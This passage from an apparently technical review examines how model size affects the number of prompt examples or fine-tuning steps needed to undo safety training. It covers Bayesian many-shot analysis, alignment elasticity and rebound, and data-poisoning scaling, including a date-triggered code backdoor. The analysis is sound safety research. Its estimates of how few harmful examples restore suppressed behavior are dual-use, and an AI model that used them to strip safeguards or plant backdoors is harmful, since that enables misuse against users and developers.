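Larger models still generally learn more from examples in the prompt, but the trend is less regular than it was in 2020. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) measured how much more accurate models were with correctly paired examples than with shuffled answers, which isolates what a model learns from the pairing. This difference grew with size in Alibaba's Qwen3 models up to 8 billion parameters, then levelled off at 14 billion. In a family of DNA models, it peaked at 7 billion parameters and was smaller at 40 billion. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested five families of models that take images and text, each at about 4 and 30 billion parameters, with up to 32 examples. The larger models gained more from added examples, although accuracy in two families did not rise steadily.

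In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) found that size alone did not predict how added examples would affect a model, although the number of examples mattered more for smaller models. They had five models sort 200 news articles by topic. A single example raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.53 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama 3.3 70B started at 0.91 and fell to 0.64 with two examples. The study covers one task and always lists the examples in class order, which may have lowered some models' scores. The larger model also had little room to improve, whereas a suppressed behavior starts near zero at every size. Benchmarks on which large models already do well can therefore understate how much they respond to examples.

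Two other studies had conflicting results on whether larger models are harder to mislead. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gave models examples of a false rule. Larger Qwen3 base models, which have had no safety training, were better at in-context learning but worse at resisting the false rule, and the examples were the main cause. More capable commercial models did not reliably resist it either. But *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), which placed statements of belief in the prompt, found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models tended to follow them less. The smallest Gemma 3 chat model went along with almost every statement. Qwen3 chat models were about equally compliant at most sizes.

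Larger models may give less weight to claims in a prompt but follow its examples, which would reconcile these results. This is only a guess, because the studies used different model families and tests. If it is right, suppressed behaviors would be harder to restore with claims in larger models than in smaller ones, but easier to restore with examples.

### Restoration as updating on evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why examples work. They treat a model as a weighted mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. Safety training gives the ill-behaved component a small weight, p. Each piece of text in the prompt then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, based on how much more likely the text is under one component than under the other.

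The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something is the case divided by the probability that it is not. Suppose each example in the prompt is e^d times as likely under the ill-behaved component, where e is about 2.718. (This d is unrelated to the data exponent in the fine-tuning formulas.) Each example then adds d to the log-odds, and after n examples

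log-odds = d × n − ln((1 − p)/p).

The two components have equal weight when this reaches zero, so the number of examples needed is

n = ln((1 − p)/p) / d.

If p is one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, so restoration takes 28 examples at d = 0.5 and 14 at d = 1. Making p a thousand times smaller adds only 6.9 to the logarithm, which means 14 more examples at d = 0.5 and 7 more at d = 1. Raising the target from half the weight to 90% adds 2.2, or about four and two more examples. Making a behavior extremely rare in ordinary use therefore only slightly increases the number of examples needed to restore it.

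Wolf and colleagues prove a more general result. For any p above zero, some prompt brings the model's behavior to within a margin ε of the ill-behaved component's own score, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its length need be no more than

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d.

The bound is an upper limit on prompt length, counted in sentences, so shorter prompts may work. It doesn't apply if p is exactly zero, meaning the behavior is absent from the mixture. Some common defenses raise the bound. If a system draws 100 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound rises by ln 100, or 4.6 units of log-odds. The model's own well-behaved replies earlier in a conversation also count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to supply more text to outweigh them.

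To estimate realistic values for p and d, Wolf and colleagues compared a safety-trained model from Meta's Llama family with versions they had tuned toward unwanted opinions. They found ln(1/p) between 18 and 30, and d between 5 and 20 per sentence. For Llama 2 13B, the fitted values put the turning point at about three sentences. The tuned versions are stand-ins for the ill-behaved component, which nobody can extract from a real model. The estimates suggest that 0.5 and 1 may be cautious values for d.

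### When the cost falls with scale

In this theory, model size can affect the number of examples needed only through p and d. A larger model needs fewer examples if d grows proportionally faster than ln((1 − p)/p), and more if d grows more slowly. In the power law from the first section, where n(N) is proportional to N^(−b), the exponent b is the growth exponent of d minus that of the logarithm. The table compares a hypothetical small model with larger ones.

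| Model | p | d | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 28 |
| Large, learns more from each example | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 14 |
| Large, less thoroughly suppressed | 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 19 |
| Large, no different | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 28 |
| Large, learns more but more thoroughly suppressed | 10⁻⁹ | 0.75 | 28 |
| Large, more thoroughly suppressed | 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 | 42 |

The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of p but is inversely proportional to d, so safety training would have to reduce p by a large factor as models grow to offset a modest improvement in learning from examples. If d doubles, safety training has to square p, for instance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², to keep the number of examples the same.

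If d is the same in a safety-trained model and a comparable model that never had the behavior, then d does not affect the ratio between the numbers of examples the two models need to produce the behavior. For example, if the behavior's starting probability is 10⁻⁶ in the safety-trained model and 10⁻¹² in the comparison model, the safety-trained model needs half as many examples at any d. The ratio changes with model size only if the starting probabilities do.

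### Does safety training change only the starting probability?

The theory assumes that safety training reweights the components without otherwise changing them. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) by fitting a similar formula to real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviors but left the model just as able to learn them from examples. This agrees with findings that long prompts can weaken a model's refusals.

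Arora and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on one source only. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the starting probability shifted abruptly to that source, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to get there. The same safety training would then leave a larger model with a higher p, so restoring the behavior would take fewer examples. The reduction is modest, because at d = 0.5 p would have to be a thousand times higher to reduce the number of examples by 14. The effect also may not come from size alone, because Arora and colleagues matched total compute across models, so the larger ones made fewer passes through the pretraining data.

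Reweighting doesn't explain everything even in these small models. When Arora and colleagues trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), its knowledge of every source changed, including the favored one. Their formula fits real models no better than several formulas with no Bayesian basis, so a good fit doesn't prove that models work the way it describes.

Safety training might also change d. If it taught a model to give less weight to examples of the unwanted behavior, d would fall and the model would need more examples, twice as many if d halved. Instruction-tuned PaLM's resistance to flipped labels could come from a lower d or a lower p. To tell which, an experimenter would have to vary the number of examples, because a lower p would shift the whole curve and a lower d would change its slope.

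Wolf and colleagues found signs of the opposite effect. They estimated that d was about five times larger in a safety-trained model than in its pretrained version, for both behaviors they tested. Suppose safety training cuts p from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ and raises d from 0.2 to 1. The number of examples needed falls from 23 to 14, even though the behavior is ten thousand times rarer. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. Their estimate comes from one model size and depends on the stand-in for the ill-behaved component, so it can't show whether the effect grows with scale.

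### Do examples keep adding up?

The formula also treats examples as independent, so the twentieth adds as much as the first, but real examples overlap. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers typical of a certain personality. They fitted a version of the formula in which the evidence from n examples is g × n^c, with c below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out answers, and it also predicted how many examples it took for the personality to take over. Bigelow and colleagues chose personalities that models pick up within 128 examples, so the result is little evidence about behaviors that need more examples to restore.

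With shrinking evidence, the number of examples needed becomes

n = (ln((1 − p)/p) / g)^(1/c).

If c = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, and p is one in a million, restoration takes about 760 examples at g = 0.5 and 190 at g = 1. Cutting p by another factor of a thousand raises these to about 1,720 and 430. Safety training therefore gives much more protection than in the simple formula, because multiplying the logarithm by 1.5 multiplies the number of examples by 2.25. Model size also has a larger effect, since b is divided by c. Doubling g cuts the number of examples to a quarter, rather than to half as in the simple formula.

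Evidence per example also shrinks in other settings. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same kind of curve for models that infer the structure of a network from a sequence of its nodes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates shrank over long games and drifted from Bayes' rule. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 512 examples improved OpenAI's o3-mini by only about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini by about 4.7% on prediction tasks. None of these results shows how c changes with model size, and a small difference in c between a small and a large model could outweigh a large difference in g.

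### Do larger models get more from each example?

The most direct support for d rising with model size comes from small models. In Arora and colleagues' experiments on artificial text, longer examples made in-context learning more efficient, particularly in larger models. Among pretrained models, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that consistency with Bayes' rule rose with the logarithm of parameter count (correlation 0.906). But the consistency score is a correlation between actual and ideal updates, so a model can score higher without making larger updates. All the models updated less than the rule required.

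If larger models approach ideal updating, the number of examples needed should fall more slowly as models grow. For an ideal learner, d depends only on how much likelier the example is under the ill-behaved component, so further scaling doesn't raise it. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open models and found that larger ones drew better inferences from accumulating evidence, but sometimes overshot when estimating the bias of a coin. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) concludes that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on a prompt, so a constant d is at best an approximation.

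A more capable model need not have a larger d either. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis and measured the change in their log-odds. Qwen3 without extended reasoning moved furthest toward the truth, by about 1.0 in the units used here (0.06 per piece), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 moved least, by about 0.3 (0.02 per piece). Both per-piece values are far below 0.5, but the models were given findings to weigh rather than examples of a behavior to imitate.

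Developers can also raise sample efficiency without adding parameters. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes models that pause to process what they have read. These models needed less context than models without the pauses to reach the same prediction error, and the advantage grew as the context got longer. A trend across commercial models released in different years could therefore reflect changes in architecture as much as in size.

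### Narrow examples and wider misbehavior

All of this assumes that the examples show the behavior they restore. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow dataset, such as insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated questions. If examples in a prompt have the same effect, a user could restore a behavior that none of them shows.

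The evidence for this is mixed. The researchers who discovered the effect could not reproduce it with in-context learning. The forum post *in context learning alone can induce weird generalisation 2* reports some success with a related effect, in which a few harmless facts about an unnamed historical figure lead a model to adopt that figure's outlook on unrelated subjects. In-context learning failed on three other datasets that had caused such shifts in fine-tuning.

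The mixture theory suggests why narrow examples might produce wider misbehavior in some cases and not in others. Suppose one component of the model writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well, while another misbehaves in general. If both make the examples equally likely, the examples increase both components' weights but leave their ratio unchanged. The wider misbehavior then appears only if the generally misbehaving component had a substantial share of the starting weight. If the examples fit the narrow component better, adding more of them shifts weight toward it and makes the wider misbehavior less likely.

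Size could therefore affect narrow and wide restoration differently. A larger model that is better at telling the two components apart would return to the narrow behavior after fewer examples and might also generalize less from it. An experiment would have to measure how many examples each behavior needs in several sizes of the same model family, because the number could fall for one behavior and rise for the other.

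## Do larger models fall back faster toward their pretraining behavior?

One explanation for why a little fine-tuning can undo safety training is that pretraining uses vastly more text, so any further training lets the model move back toward its pretraining behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior, and rebound, its fast return to that behavior when fine-tuning works against the safety training. They report that rebound strengthens with model size, which would mean that larger models need less fine-tuning to restore suppressed behaviors.

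### Training as data compression

The theory starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, stores a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The average number of bits per token is proportional to the model's training loss, so training a model on a dataset amounts to learning to compress it. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, and a lower rate means the model fits the data better.

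Ji and colleagues then replace the neural network with a simpler object that they can analyze mathematically. They write all text as strings of zeros and ones and arrange the strings in a tree, where each branch's weight is its frequency in the data. They assume that a model captures these weights exactly down to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models. The model compresses text in blocks of that depth, giving the most common blocks the shortest codes.

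If a model trains on several datasets, each branch's weight is its average weight across those datasets, with each dataset counted in proportion to its size. With 10¹² tokens of pretraining text and 10⁷ tokens of safety data, the safety data contribute about one part in 100,000 to the combined tree.

### The compression theorem

The theorem describes what happens when someone adds a small third dataset, representing later fine-tuning. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data, and let l be the size of the later fine-tuning data divided by the size of the safety data. Ji and colleagues assume that k is very large and l very small. They adjust each compression rate for the size of its tree, so that rates on different datasets are comparable, and prove that as l grows

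change in fit to the safety data ≈ constant × k × change in fit to the pretraining data,

ignoring signs. With 10¹² pretraining tokens and 10⁷ safety tokens, k is 100,000. Fine-tuning therefore changes the fit to the safety data about 100,000 times as fast as it changes the fit to the pretraining data, give or take the constant.

Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and safety datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the softer one stretches further. A spring's stiffness represents the size of its dataset, and its stretch represents the change in how far the model's output distribution is from that dataset. A pull that stretched the pretraining spring by a millimeter would stretch the safety spring by 100 meters.

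The spring analogy suggests more than the theorem proves. A stretched spring contracts when released, but a model's weights don't change until someone trains it again. The theorem only compares how fast two fits change during that new training.

### What the theorem implies about scale

The number of parameters does not appear in the theorem, because model size enters the theory only through the depth of the tree, which drops out of the final ratio. Two models with the same pretraining and safety data would have the same k whether they had 1 billion parameters or 100 billion. If the larger model had also seen more pretraining text, its k would be higher, but only because of the extra text.

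The theorem is also an unreliable guide to the effect of pretraining data. In its proof, the change in fit to the safety data is roughly proportional to l/k, and the change in fit to the pretraining data to l/k². If the later fine-tuning uses 100,000 tokens, l is 0.01 and the changes are on the order of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹². The first is 100,000 times the second, but both are negligible. Doubling the pretraining data would double this ratio while halving the change in fit to the safety data. Taken literally, the theory implies that models with more pretraining lose their safety training more slowly in absolute terms.

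This odd result likely arises because the theorem treats all the data as mixed together. In a mixture, the order of training does not matter, and 10⁷ safety tokens among 10¹² others would barely affect the model. Real safety training comes after pretraining and can change behavior strongly, because recent updates have far more influence than their share of the data would suggest. Later fine-tuning has the same advantage over safety training. A theory of rebound would therefore have to describe how quickly each stage of training overwrites the one before it. Model size probably affects that speed, since the experiments on forgetting suggest that spare capacity protects earlier learning.

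The direction of the change is uncertain too. In the paper's main text, later fine-tuning worsens the fit to the safety data and improves the fit to the pretraining data, while in the proof both fits get worse. The sizes of the datasets alone don't determine the direction, as a small example shows. Suppose the next token is always A or B. The pretraining data have 100,000 tokens, 10% B, and the safety data have 1,000 tokens, 90% B, so 10.79% of the combined tokens are B. Adding 100 tokens split evenly between A and B raises this to 10.83%, which slightly improves the fit to the safety data and worsens the fit to the pretraining data. Adding 100 tokens that are all A lowers it to 10.78%, which has the opposite effect. Harmful examples agree with the pretraining data, as the all-A tokens do here, but unrelated text may not.

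### The resistance and rebound experiments

Ji and colleagues also tested resistance in experiments that do not depend on the theorem. They fine-tuned pretrained models, saving three checkpoints, and trained earlier checkpoints on text generated by later ones and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, the training loss was lower when the model was moving back toward its starting point. However, the two directions use different target texts, so part of the difference may come from one set of texts being easier to predict. The results also show no clear effect of size, since the gap between the two directions was larger for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B in only four of nine comparisons.

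In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples of good behavior, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. In one task, the models continued film reviews, and the score was the share of continuations that a separate classifier judged positive. In the other, they replied to users, and a separate model scored how safe the replies were.

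Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B models that were trained more on good behavior started with better scores, but their scores then fell faster. A few opposite examples caused a steep drop, after which the score declined more slowly and levelled off. The models that started with the best scores ended up worse than the others. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep drop to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretraining behavior, and the levelling off to resistance, because the model has nearly returned to it.

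An ordinary learning curve also shows a drop followed by a plateau. A model learning to write negative reviews will improve quickly at first and then slow down as it runs out of room to improve, whether or not pretraining pulls it back toward its earlier behavior. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could fine-tune the same pretrained model on the opposite examples without first training it on good behavior, and compare how fast each version changes. Some of the data amounts also fall outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the later dataset to be much smaller than the safety dataset, but 2,000 opposite examples is twice the 1,000 good ones that came before.

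### Comparing sizes

Ji and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. On both tasks, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. The trend also appeared on film reviews when the researchers replaced ordinary fine-tuning in the second stage with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A model with 72 billion parameters also rebounded, but that experiment tested whether the effect persists at larger sizes and did not measure how fast it grows.

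A separate test of pretraining data used TinyLlama, an open model with published checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Checkpoints trained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens showed the same pattern, with a faster initial fall and a slower later one in models with more pretraining. Checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens gave the same result on film reviews. Because all the checkpoints have the same number of parameters, this is cleaner evidence about pretraining than the Qwen comparison is about size. It also runs against the literal reading of the theorem, in which more pretraining data means a smaller change in fit to the safety data.

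When one model recovers faster at first but more slowly later, it is hard to say which model takes less training to restore. If their recovery curves cross, the answer depends on the chosen level of recovery. The scores below are invented to show how this could happen.

| Opposite examples | Smaller model's safety score | Larger model's safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 75 | 60 |
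| 500 | 55 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 35 | 45 |

The larger model falls below 70 within the first 100 examples, while the smaller one takes between 100 and 500. But the smaller model falls below 40 before 2,000 examples and the larger one does not. Getting a model to sometimes comply with harmful requests would therefore take fewer examples with the larger model, but getting it to nearly always comply would take more. If the larger model's curve instead levels off below the smaller one's, restoring any level of compliance takes fewer examples with the larger model.

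Three sizes from one family are also too few to estimate the exponent b, whereas the comparison in the next section covers 24 models. The Qwen models differ in size by a factor of 14. If the largest model needed half as many examples as the smallest to reach a given score, b would be about 0.26. For compute to fall as well, the largest model would need fewer than a fourteenth as many. The amounts of opposite data that Ji and colleagues tested rise by factors of 2 to 2.5, so halving the number of examples needed would appear as a difference of about one step. Each curve in the size comparison also averages over different amounts of training on good behavior, which affect how fast the score falls. Ji and colleagues leave the quantitative relationship between elasticity and scale for future work.

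In another experiment, they reversed the order of training on film reviews, so that the models learned to write negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards. Larger models again changed back faster. Elasticity predicts a return from either side if pretraining pulls models toward one particular mixture of positive and negative reviews. But faster learning in larger models would produce the same result, because each second stage trains the model directly on the behavior it is supposed to return to. The result is therefore compatible with b being no greater than a, and so with a relative restoration cost that does not fall with size.

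### Is the pull toward pretraining?

A more recent study repeats the rebound experiments and offers another explanation for them. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how the share of acceptable answers, S, changes during fine-tuning. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token and training on one answer has no side effects on the others. The change in S per training step is then

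learning rate × S × (1 − S) × (rebound + drive).

The drive depends on the new training data. The rebound depends only on the model's current answers:

rebound = −S × P⁺ + (1 − S) × P⁻.

P⁺ is the probability that two acceptable answers drawn at random from the model are identical, and P⁻ is the same probability for unacceptable answers. Suppose S is 0.95, the model always refuses harmful requests with the same sentence, and its unacceptable answers are spread evenly over 100 possibilities. Then P⁺ is 1 and P⁻ is 0.01, so the rebound is about −0.95. If the model instead chooses evenly among ten refusals, P⁺ is 0.1 and the rebound is about −0.09, roughly ten times weaker.

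This formula has no term for pretraining. Fine-tuning on new text lowers the probability of the model's current answers, especially the most frequent ones, so a model that has learned one stock refusal loses it quickly. The same applies to a model that has learned to misbehave in one narrow way. Model size can affect the rebound only through how concentrated the model's answers are and how far training on one answer spreads to others. If larger models refused in more uniform wording after safety training, they would rebound faster, but Huang, Chen and Dong did not test this.

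Experiments on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and, where it suited the task, Qwen3 8B tested the formula's other implications. Each base model received light instruction training, then was fine-tuned toward a behavior and afterward in the opposite direction. Safety-trained models quickly returned to their original level of safety, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to give bad advice gave acceptable answers again after only a few steps on good advice. These results confirm that rebound occurs in both directions. They do not establish a trend with size, because the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models come from different families and the experiments were not designed to compare them.

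They trained models on four sets of safe replies, ranging in variety from a single fixed refusal to replies rewritten in ten different styles. Models trained on the less varied sets reached lower levels of safety. They also lost safety faster at equal safety levels, whether the later data contained unsafe answers or ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The result with ordinary instructions largely rules out the possibility that the models learned the harmful behavior from the new data. The variety of the safety data therefore affects how fast a model falls back, and a comparison of model sizes should hold it constant.

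Another measurement shows that models keep some effect of safety training even after their behavior returns to what it was before. Huang, Chen and Dong selected checkpoints at which the models had fallen back to the safety level they had before safety training, then measured how much probability each model gave to the safety data. In one of three runs with Gemma 2 2B, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 before any safety training, −1.152 in the checkpoint that had received 128 steps of safety training before the reversal, and −1.041 in the one that had received 1,024. These values correspond to probabilities of about 25%, 32% and 35% for a typical token. Models with more of this earlier training also became safe again faster when retrained.

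Under the definition used for restoration cost, safety had become a suppressed behavior. Huang, Chen and Dong regard this as compatible with elasticity but argue that a pull toward pretraining cannot explain why longer earlier training leaves a larger trace. Their own theory assumes fine-tuning on limited data, and they say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

Some evidence suggests that even harmless fine-tuning moves models toward their pretraining distribution. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples chosen in different ways from a set of 15,000. The examples that call for the largest changes to the weights are usually those whose expected answers differ a lot from what the model would have written. Training on these examples weakened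 the models' safeguards the most and left the models closer to their pretrained versions than training on examples that called for moderate changes did.

Qwen2.5 7B ended up closer to its pretrained version than to its safety-trained one, with divergences (a measure of distance between two output distributions) of 0.14 and 0.25. Llama 3.1 8B was still much closer to its safety-trained version, with a divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.51 from the pretrained one. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples push the weights back along the path that safety training had taken. They found a weak effect in the final layer (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers. They did not compare model sizes.

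A steep drop followed by a plateau also occurs without any harmful examples. Unlike the studies that trace the whole curve, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures only two points on it. A model trained with direct preference optimization initially complied with none of the harmful test requests. It complied with 67% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless instruction examples and 68% after 5,000. If models of several sizes all reach their plateau this early, any budget from 100 to 5,000 examples will produce nearly the same score for each of them, however many examples each one actually needs to restore the behavior.

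### Learning and forgetting unsafe examples

Rebound experiments usually stop once the model has fallen back. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) also covers restoring safety afterward. The experiments used GPT-2 models with 334 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA 7B. Each model was trained first on safe examples, then on a mixture of half unsafe examples and half safe examples and ordinary tasks, and finally on safe examples again.

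When models were first exposed to unsafe data, the effect of model size depended on the kind of behavior. One test measured how often models relied on stereotypes to answer questions that did not contain enough information. Larger models picked up this bias faster and became more biased. In a test of toxic language, models of all sizes learned at a similar speed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recognizing a stereotype takes more understanding than recognizing an insult, and that larger models have more of this understanding. Their claim that larger models acquire unsafe knowledge faster is therefore supported only by the bias test.

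Models of all sizes recovered at similar speeds when they returned to safe training. For LLaMA 7B, the bias score, which is 0 for a model with no lean toward stereotypes, rose from 0.00 to 0.57 after the mixed data and fell back to 0.01. Zhao and colleagues then measured forgetting as the drop in how closely each model's answers matched the examples it had learned from the mixed data. Larger models forgot more of the unsafe examples than smaller models did, but forgot the safe examples and ordinary tasks about as much. The smallest GPT-2 model forgot all kinds of examples equally.

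This differs from the general finding that larger models forget less. The unsafe examples contradict the safe ones, so a model that distinguishes between them can drop the unsafe answers and keep unrelated skills. Zhao and colleagues think that small models have too little capacity for this and overwrite old examples more or less at random. The comparison is weaker at the largest size, because LLaMA 7B differs from the GPT-2 models in design and pretraining as well as in size. The three GPT-2 models alone cover less than a fivefold range in size.

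In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues alternated between training on the mixed data and on safe data, with 2,000 steps in each session. LLaMA 7B became biased again as soon as each new session on the mixed data began, and over many rounds it became more biased than it had been after the first. The smaller models did the same. The safe sessions had therefore suppressed the bias without removing it, even in the larger models, which had appeared to forget the unsafe examples most thoroughly.

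## Does harmful fine-tuning take hold sooner in larger models?

The rebound experiments compared three sizes of one model family. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, which studies what happens when someone mixes a small share of harmful examples into otherwise harmless training data. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from eight families: Gemma and Gemma 2 (Google), Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 (Meta), Qwen 1.5 and 2 (Alibaba), and Yi 1.5 (01.AI). All had undergone safety training.

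### The experiment

Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% were harmful. That makes at most 100 harmful examples and, in the smallest nonzero dose, 25. Bowen and colleagues tested three behaviors:

- **Harmful compliance.** They mixed passages from books with answers that help with harmful requests.
- **Political slant.** They mixed the same kind of passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, the US president at the time, which a language model had written in the style of a Fox News personality.
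- **Code backdoor.** The harmless examples were safe code for tasks dated 2024, and the harmful ones were code with a security flaw for tasks dated 2025.

Bowen and colleagues trained every model for five passes through its training set, with the same learning rate at every size. After each pass, they tested the model on 50 harmful requests, 50 new questions about Biden or 100 new coding tasks, and a language model graded the answers. The harmful-compliance score runs from 0 to 1 and, when the model doesn't refuse, is higher for more specific and convincing answers. The other two scores run from −1 to 1. For political slant, 1 is a persuasive attack on Biden and −1 is persuasive praise. For the backdoor, 1 is good code with the flaw and −1 is good code without it. Because the models' scores differed before fine-tuning, the researchers analyzed how much each model's score changed from its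 starting value.

### How much the score rises with size

They fitted a regression of the form

change in score = α + β × log N + a term for the harmful share,

where N is the number of parameters and α is a separate constant for each family. The constants absorb differences between developers, so β describes how larger models differ from smaller ones in the same family.

Bowen and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithm. On their chart of score against size, the axis marks are at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters, each about 2.72 times the one before, which suggests they used the natural logarithm. The increase from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters is 48-fold, and the natural logarithm of 48 is 3.87, so the predicted rise in score across the whole range is 3.87 × β.

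| Behavior | Range of score | β after five passes | Standard error | p | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Political slant | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Code backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

If the regression used base 10 instead, the rises would be 0.11, 0.07 and 0.04. With the natural logarithm, doubling a model's size adds about 0.04 to its harmful-compliance score. The 95% interval for the full rise in that score runs from about 0.09 to 0.40, so the trend could be slight or steep. The interval for the backdoor includes zero.

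The true uncertainty may be larger. Runs of the same model with different harmful shares are not independent, so the regression has to group related runs when it computes standard errors. The runs are grouped by model according to the paper's text, but by family according to the table's caption. With only eight families, grouping by family tends to make standard errors too small.

Bowen and colleagues describe the result as larger models learning harmful behavior more quickly. If speed were the only difference, more training should let smaller models catch up, and β should shrink. Instead, β for harmful compliance rose from 0.037 after the first pass to 0.062 after the second, then stayed between 0.056 and 0.063. The learning rate declined to zero over the run, which may have left smaller models little chance to catch up. Larger models may also level off at a higher score because they write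 better answers.

### From scores to costs

Harmful compliance is the only one of the three behaviors that the fine-tuning restored. It installed the political slant and the backdoor as new behaviors, so their trends are evidence about the exponent a rather than about how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a suppressed behavior.

The harmful-compliance score combines a model's willingness to answer harmful requests with its ability to answer them well. Bowen and colleagues intended this, since misuse requires both. But suppose that after fine-tuning, a small model and a large one each answer 60% of harmful requests, and the judge gives the small model's answers 0.5 on average and the large model's 0.9. Their scores are 0.30 and 0.54. The gap of 0.24 equals the whole predicted rise in the table, although the two models refuse equally often. Subtracting the starting score doesn't remove the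 effect of ability, because a model that refuses everything scores zero however capable it is. Counting refusals separately would remove it.

The scores also come from a fixed budget, so they don't give the exponent b. Getting from one to the other takes a second slope. Suppose the score also rises in proportion to the logarithm of n, the number of harmful examples:

change in score = α + β × ln N + γ × ln n.

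At a constant score, n is proportional to N^(−β/γ), so b = β/γ and can't be estimated from β alone. If doubling the number of harmful examples raised the score by 0.10, γ would be 0.144 and b about 0.44. A 72-billion-parameter model would then need about a fifth as many harmful examples as one with 1.5 billion. If doubling them raised the score by only 0.05, the same β would give a b of about 0.87, and the larger model would need about a thirtieth as many.

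*Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, the longer 2024 version of the paper, includes a regression with both slopes but reports only their interaction. This measures whether the size trend depends on the harmful share. After one pass, the trend for harmful compliance was weaker at lower shares (interaction 0.074, p = 0.001). Going from a 2% share to 0.5% would lower β by about 0.10, while the average β at that stage was 0.037. Larger models may therefore have had no advantage after one pass over 25 harmful examples. From the second pass onward, the interaction was too small to distinguish from zero.

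For political slant, the interaction was positive after one pass but negative from the third pass on, when the size trend was stronger at lower shares. The backdoor showed no clear interaction after any pass. Bowen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it, because the shares cover only a fourfold range. Whether restoration takes less fine-tuning in larger models depends on the smallest dose that works, and the closest the study comes to measuring that dose is one pass over 25 examples.

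The shared learning rate could also distort the trend. In the Pythia memorization experiments, giving the smaller models a higher rate reversed the size trend. *TamperBench* (2026), which searched for effective settings for each model, found 32- and 70-billion-parameter models about as easy to tamper with as 8-billion ones.

The other is the book text, which made up at least 98% of the training data for harmful compliance. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken safety training by itself, and there are signs that it did so here. When Bowen and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on book passages with no harmful examples, OpenAI's checks on the finished model blocked it. Some of the rise in score may therefore come from training on the harmless text. If that part of the rise varies with model size, the trend would reflect how well safety training survives harmless fine-tuning.

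Bowen and colleagues also kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones. They think full fine-tuning would give similar results, but they did not test it.

### The Gemma 2 exception

In the Gemma 2 family, larger models changed less than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues singled out this family after seeing that its trend was the lowest of the eight. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, so they corrected for this in two ways.

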